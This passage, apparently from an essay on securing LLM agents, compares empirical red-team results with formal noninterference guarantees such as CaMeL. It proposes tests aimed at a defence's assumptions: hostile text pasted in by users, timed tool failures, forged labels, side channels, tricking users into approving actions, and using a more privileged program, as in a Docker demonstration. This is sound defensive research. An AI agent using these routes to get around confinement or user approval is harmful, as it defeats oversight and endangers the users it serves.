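Even then, the result applies only to attacks of the same kind, and Claude Opus 5's results changed drastically when a better-trained attacker tried the same scenarios. A noninterference theorem isn't limited to one kind of attack for the outputs it protects. However, a forgotten label or an unnoticed channel can mean that the theorem doesn't apply to the system in use, and rereading the proof won't reveal the mistake.

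The most useful tests of a proven defence therefore target its assumptions. Trying more injections on CaMeL's planner would reveal little, since the planner never reads them. A tester would learn more by getting a user to paste in hostile text, making tools fail at chosen moments, or timing the agent's requests. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol that includes forged labels, attempts to trick users into approving actions, and searches for side channels, but their own experiment included none of these.

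The same applies to the write-confinement rule. Its guarantee for files outside the store needs no assumption about the model, so testing it with cleverer injections would waste effort. Lisichkin's Docker demonstration was a better test because it targeted the assumption that the agent can't use a more privileged program.
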